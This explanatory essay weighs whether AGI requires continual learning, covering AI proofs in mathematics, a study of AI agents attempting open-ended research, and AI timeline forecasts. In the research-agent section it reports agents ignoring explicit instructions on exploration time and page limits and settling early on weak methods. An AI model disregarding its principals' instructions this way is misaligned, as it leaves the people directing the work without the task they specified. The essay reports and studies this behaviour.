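| Outperforms people at most valuable work (OpenAI) | Only if most work splits into separate tasks | Probably |
| Can generate $100 billion in profit (reported) | Quite possibly | Quite possibly |
| Matches people in ten faculties (Google DeepMind) | No, if the tests run over several sessions | Possibly |
| Scores 100% across ten abilities (the AGI score) | No, 90% at most | Possibly, by means of a workaround |

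Tworek's standard for AGI is a system that gets itself unstuck. A system as good as an expert at every task would do that whenever an expert could, so it would meet his standard without any continual learning.

The imagined system may still need to learn, because "every task" can include tasks that require learning. Nobody can expertly run a school for a year, for example, without getting to know the teachers and parents. The system would have to learn about them during the year, at least in its context, and would lose that knowledge when the task ended. This forgetting matters less the longer the tasks a frozen system can handle, since it would start from scratch about 250 times in a working year if its tasks lasted a day, but only once if they lasted a year.

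Starting again also takes an AI system less time than it would take a person. An accountant who forgot every client overnight would spend each day rereading files, while a model can read a year of correspondence in minutes.

The system would do worst against people who adapt to it. Suppose it investigates insurance fraud, and one gang finds a kind of false claim it always approves. The gang can use the trick every day until somebody notices and warns the system, or its developer releases a new model. A human investigator might also miss the first false claim, but would probably become suspicious by the twentieth. A good note could fix this particular fault if the system or somebody else noticed it.

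### Mathematics without lasting learning

In 2026, AI solved several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. It should have struggled with them if continual learning were necessary to transform research. The results may therefore count against Tworek's argument, but only if the systems' weights stayed fixed while they worked.

The model's weights very probably stayed fixed during the work on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The startup that found the proof was using another company's model, and outside users can't normally retrain such a model partway through a three-day run. The weights probably also stayed fixed when about 60 copies of Claude proved a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic owns Claude's weights and could have changed them, but nothing in the episode required it.

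The AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem is less certain as evidence about frozen weights. It took 88 hours, which is long enough for test-time training, so it counts only if nobody updated the weights during that time. Some of the year's smaller records clearly came from changing weights, including TTT-Discover's new bound for the Erdős overlap problem.

This uncertainty matters less for the claim about transformation, though, because a system that changes its weights for one problem and then discards the changes isn't a continual learner either. Tworek's argument would have support if a system had solved a famous problem because of what it retained from earlier work it did after its release, but none of these cases looks like that. The lasting improvements came mainly from developers training and releasing better models.

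Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well. A mathematician can state an open problem in a page or two, and a program such as Lean can check the answer. Someone can also write down the result completely. Once Lean has accepted a proof, a model that has never seen the problem can use the theorem as safely as the model that proved it. People can't pass on the experience of running a school so easily.

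So AI can transform at least one field of research without continual learning. The results are much weaker evidence about jobs, because few people prove theorems for a living, and most work doesn't consist of complete problems with checkable answers.

### Research without an answer key

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its successes on verifiable tasks can be misleading. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones.

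Their main evidence so far comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

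The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did almost all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had answered a question about this wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with ideas much like the authors' but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach again, although they finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

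The agents also received plenty of criticism. One revised its paper after each of ten rounds of review by other AI systems, and every round ended in a "Weak Reject". The reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later considered most serious, such as hand-picked examples. The agent added caveats and narrowed its claims, but it needed to rethink the study.

This study is the best evidence so far for Tworek's description of a model that fails, is told why, and still doesn't recover. It shows what agents did after criticism, which METR's poor results on judgement do not. But the study is small, and its reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They had also already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness failed in much the same ways, but newer models have since replaced both that model and Opus 4.8.

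It is also unclear whether continual learning would have helped. The criticism was already in the agents' context or files, so they hadn't forgotten it, but they treated a fatal flaw as one item on a long list of minor ones. Human researchers learn to tell fatal flaws from minor ones over years of rejected papers, which is a kind of continual learning. A developer might instead train that judgement into a model before release. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress through RL. They can't yet show that they have one, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about these two papers.

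Other failures do look like failures of memory. The agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, and both papers ran past the nine-page limit. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store. The agent needed one avoidable intervention from a person and at one point forgot where certain credentials were. An employee might well forget that too, and a sentence in a file giving their location would have prevented the lapse.

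Research and economic change also depend on much more than a model's abilities. Kapoor and colleagues point out that clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so better drug discovery alone doesn't cure patients quickly. Even if a system learned from every failed molecule, its drugs would still have to go through trials. Kapoor and colleagues think reforming institutions like those that regulate trials will affect the pace of change more than improving AI will.

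AI can also change an economy without replacing the people in it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, neither of which had to learn from its users. The claim about transformation is plausible only if transformation means something more drastic, such as AI doing nearly all the work in an economy. In that case, the claim largely depends on the one about jobs.

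### What the forecasts assume

On 10 November 2026, the day Kapoor and colleagues described the chasm, the AI Futures Project published a forecast under which the chasm would have little time to matter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Such an AI would be so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

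Their biggest reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which puts the world five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November under even the most aggressive of the group's models.

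They reach their dates largely by extending trends. One method, from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), starts with how much faster AI makes software engineers. If that factor is now $u_0$ and the part above 1 doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

$$u(t)=1+(u_0-1)\,2^{t/d}$$

If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast as they would be without it, and the extra speed doubles every six months, they would be nine times as fast after two years. The November forecast extends other trends, including one in "research taste", roughly the judgement to choose good experiments. The simple methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

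None of these trends has a separate term for continual learning. The forecast therefore holds if frozen models can keep speeding up research without it, or if somebody invents it soon enough to keep the trends going. The forecast fails if, as Tworek suspects, progress is about to hit an obstacle that only continual learning can overcome, because extrapolating from past progress can't reveal an obstacle that hasn't yet slowed it.

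The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is not comparable with 2027 because an AI company can replace its researchers long before anyone automates plumbing. The comparable forecasts for AI that beats human experts are 35–65% before 2028 and about 20% before 2029, which is still a large disagreement.

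A forecast of full automation in 2040 is compatible with different views of how hard continual learning is. One forecaster might expect researchers to solve it in 2028, with robots, factories and regulation taking another twelve years. Another might expect continual learning to be the last and hardest step.

The most direct forecast about continual learning is in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). Adam Khoja helped write the definition behind the AGI score, and he and Hiscott reviewed the abilities on which GPT-5 lost marks. They concluded that ordinary research and engineering could probably fix every gap except long-term memory storage, which needed a breakthrough. They expected that breakthrough to be about as large as the first reasoning models and smaller than the invention of pre-trained transformers. Tworek led the team that trained the first reasoning model, so by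 this estimate he has already contributed to one advance of the necessary size.

Khoja gave a 50% chance of a public model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Memory storage counts for 10% of the score, so even a model with full marks everywhere else would need more than half of the memory marks to pass 95%. In a later note to his article with Hiscott, Khoja said newer models had increased his confidence in these dates.

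### If AI finds the missing method

If frozen models become good enough at AI research, they could in principle develop continual learning for their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues' definitions allow for this because they distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", which can do all of AI research and development without people and produce markedly better systems. They say such types of AI can arrive before AGI.

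Even a modest speed-up in research would matter. Karpathy estimated in 2025 that building the abilities agents lacked would take about ten years. If he was assuming the old pace of research, a constant speed-up of 1.7 times would cut that to just under six years, and a speed-up that started at 1.7 times and doubled every year would cut it to less than three. This calculation applies one company's overall rate of progress to one kind of problem, so it shows only how quickly a long estimate can shrink.

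Kirgis and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that AI could do the research on continual learning alone. Their agents gave up on promising ideas too early, and inventing a new way to learn would probably involve many ideas that fail at first. But agents already write code and run experiments well, and people can choose the direction and decide when to persist. So the labs don't need fully automated researchers to find continual learning sooner.

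Continual learning may also be easier to turn into a checkable problem than most open-ended research. Benchmarks already measure how much a system gains from earlier tasks, so agents can try thousands of changes and keep those that raise the score. It is harder to find out whether a method stays safe and stable for a year. Shao and colleagues' customer service agent, for example, would have passed a shorter test. Simulations could shorten the wait, but faster research can't entirely remove it.

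If this succeeds, the obstacle will have been temporary, but Tworek could still be right that AGI required overcoming it. He expects somebody to solve the problem by 2029, and his argument doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI does it. It would count against him if frozen models came to do most human work, including the open-ended parts, before anyone had solved it.
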